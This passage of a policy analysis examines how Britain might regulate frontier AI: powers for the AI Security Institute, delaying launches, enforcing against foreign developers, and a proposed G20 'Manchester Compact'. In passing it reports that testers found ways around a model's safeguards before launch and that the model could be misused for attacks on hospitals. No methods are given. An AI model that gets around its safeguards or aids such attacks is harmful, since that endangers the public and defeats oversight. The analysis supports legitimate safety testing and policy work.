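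Under the business committee's power to stop a launch, a model is released unless the regulator intervenes in time, so a short testing period helps the developer. Under prior approval, the developer has to wait for the regulator, which gives it a reason to provide the model early. However, a slow regulator would delay harmless models too.

Existing regulators preferred a body that coordinates their work. At least 13 of them have responsibilities that touch on AI, and they told the committee that regulation works best when it comes from people who know the sector. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) similarly warned in *AI & Human Rights*, written for the law firm Brabners, that one regulator could lack specialist knowledge of fields as different as healthcare and law. This is a good objection to a single regulator for every use of AI, but a much weaker objection to a single regulator for frontier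 models, because the ability to attack a network or explain a pathogen does not belong to any one sector.

The government's first response did not take up the proposal for a regulator. A spokesperson said Britain had the best-resourced security institute in the world to develop standards and safeguards, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. AISI dropped its work on bias in 2025, so its resources do not address the committee's concern about discrimination. The government's formal reply was due by 14 November, but three days later Ludlam and colleagues still described it as expected. TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* reported that Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, accused the government of lacking urgency and said a wait-and-see approach would mean noticing the growing risks too late.

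### How the options would have handled Fable 5 and Mythos 5.1

Two Anthropic models from 2026 show what each option could achieve. Anthropic launched Fable 5 after AISI reportedly found ways around the model's safeguards, and released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations without giving it to AISI.

| Option | Fable 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory footing, no new powers | No change, since AISI already had access | No change |
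| Power to demand access | Could guarantee a longer testing period | Access only if Anthropic wanted British customers |
| AISI as regulator | Could delay the British launch | Could require testing and approval before any British launch |
| Separate regulator using AISI's evidence | Could delay the British launch if AISI's findings arrived in time | Could require testing and approval before any British launch |

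With Fable 5, the power to delay its release would have mattered more than access to the model. But a regulator would still have needed a standard for how much resistance to attack was enough.

A British delay would also have protected people in Britain less than it seems, because a criminal in another country could have used Fable 5 to attack a British hospital while the hospital's security staff waited for access. The delay would have done more to prevent misuse by people in Britain, and the threat of a delay might have persuaded Anthropic to fix the weaknesses before launching anywhere.

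A condition on British sales would have had little effect on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not selling in Britain. It could have guaranteed that AISI tested the model before any British launch, but the test might have come months after American companies began using the model.

Parliament could write a broader rule that applied to any developer doing business in Britain, as the Australian government has proposed. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to share Mythos 5.1 or risk losing British sales of its other models. But Britain accounts for only about 3% of the world economy, so this threat would put far less pressure on Anthropic than one from the US government. British companies that rely on Anthropic's models would also suffer if it left.

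A British Act cannot override an American restriction, so the legal conflict would depend on whether Washington issued an order or only made a request. If a British law had contradicted the Commerce Department's order of June 2026, a company that obeyed the British law would have broken American law. The White House's later approach to OpenAI and Anthropic was reportedly only a request, so a company could legally have put a British duty ahead of it, and might even have welcomed a reason to decline.

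Even without American interference, British demands can be hard to enforce. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom asked 4chan, an American message board, for information and fined it £20,000 in October 2025 for not replying. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in an American court, refused to pay. A large AI company with offices and customers in London has more to lose than 4chan, so it would be more likely to comply.

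The same problem affects the business committee's plan to pause high-risk training. Narayan told MPs that none of the main frontier developers was incorporated in Britain or trained its models there. The regulator could order a company with computers in Texas to stop a training run, but in practice it could penalise only the company's British business. Chinese open-weight models are even harder to regulate, and Narayan argued that Britain must also prepare its networks and public services for models it cannot control.

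### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's answer to the limits of British law is an international agreement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. He hopes its leaders will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when they meet in that city on 27 and 28 November. 10 Downing Street set out four guardrails for it:

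- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second and third guardrails match some of the business committee's ten gaps, particularly those on reporting and verification. None of the four guardrails would give governments the power to stop a launch. The first is about people's control over AI systems, not a government's control over the companies that build them.

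The committee had asked ministers to publish their G20 objectives within three months, with priorities, milestones and a minister responsible for each. It wanted cooperation on access to models, safety assessments, incident reporting and high-risk releases, and it asked ministers to assess whether to seek a treaty. Burnham has given broad aims and a deadline. The committee also warned that seeking an international agreement must not delay protections at home. A year of negotiations would give ministers an easy reason to put off a domestic bill.

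G20 leaders usually adopt joint statements by consensus, and these statements are not legally binding. The Compact could therefore end up as another set of voluntary commitments, like those made at Bletchley and Seoul. The United States would be the most important signatory and possibly the hardest to persuade, because it opposes foreign regulation of American AI.

For a case like Mythos 5.1, Britain would need an agreement on when allies may test a model that its home government is still examining. The third guardrail calls for independent experts but does not specify which country they should come from. The United States could satisfy it with American experts alone, and AISI would still have to wait for the model.
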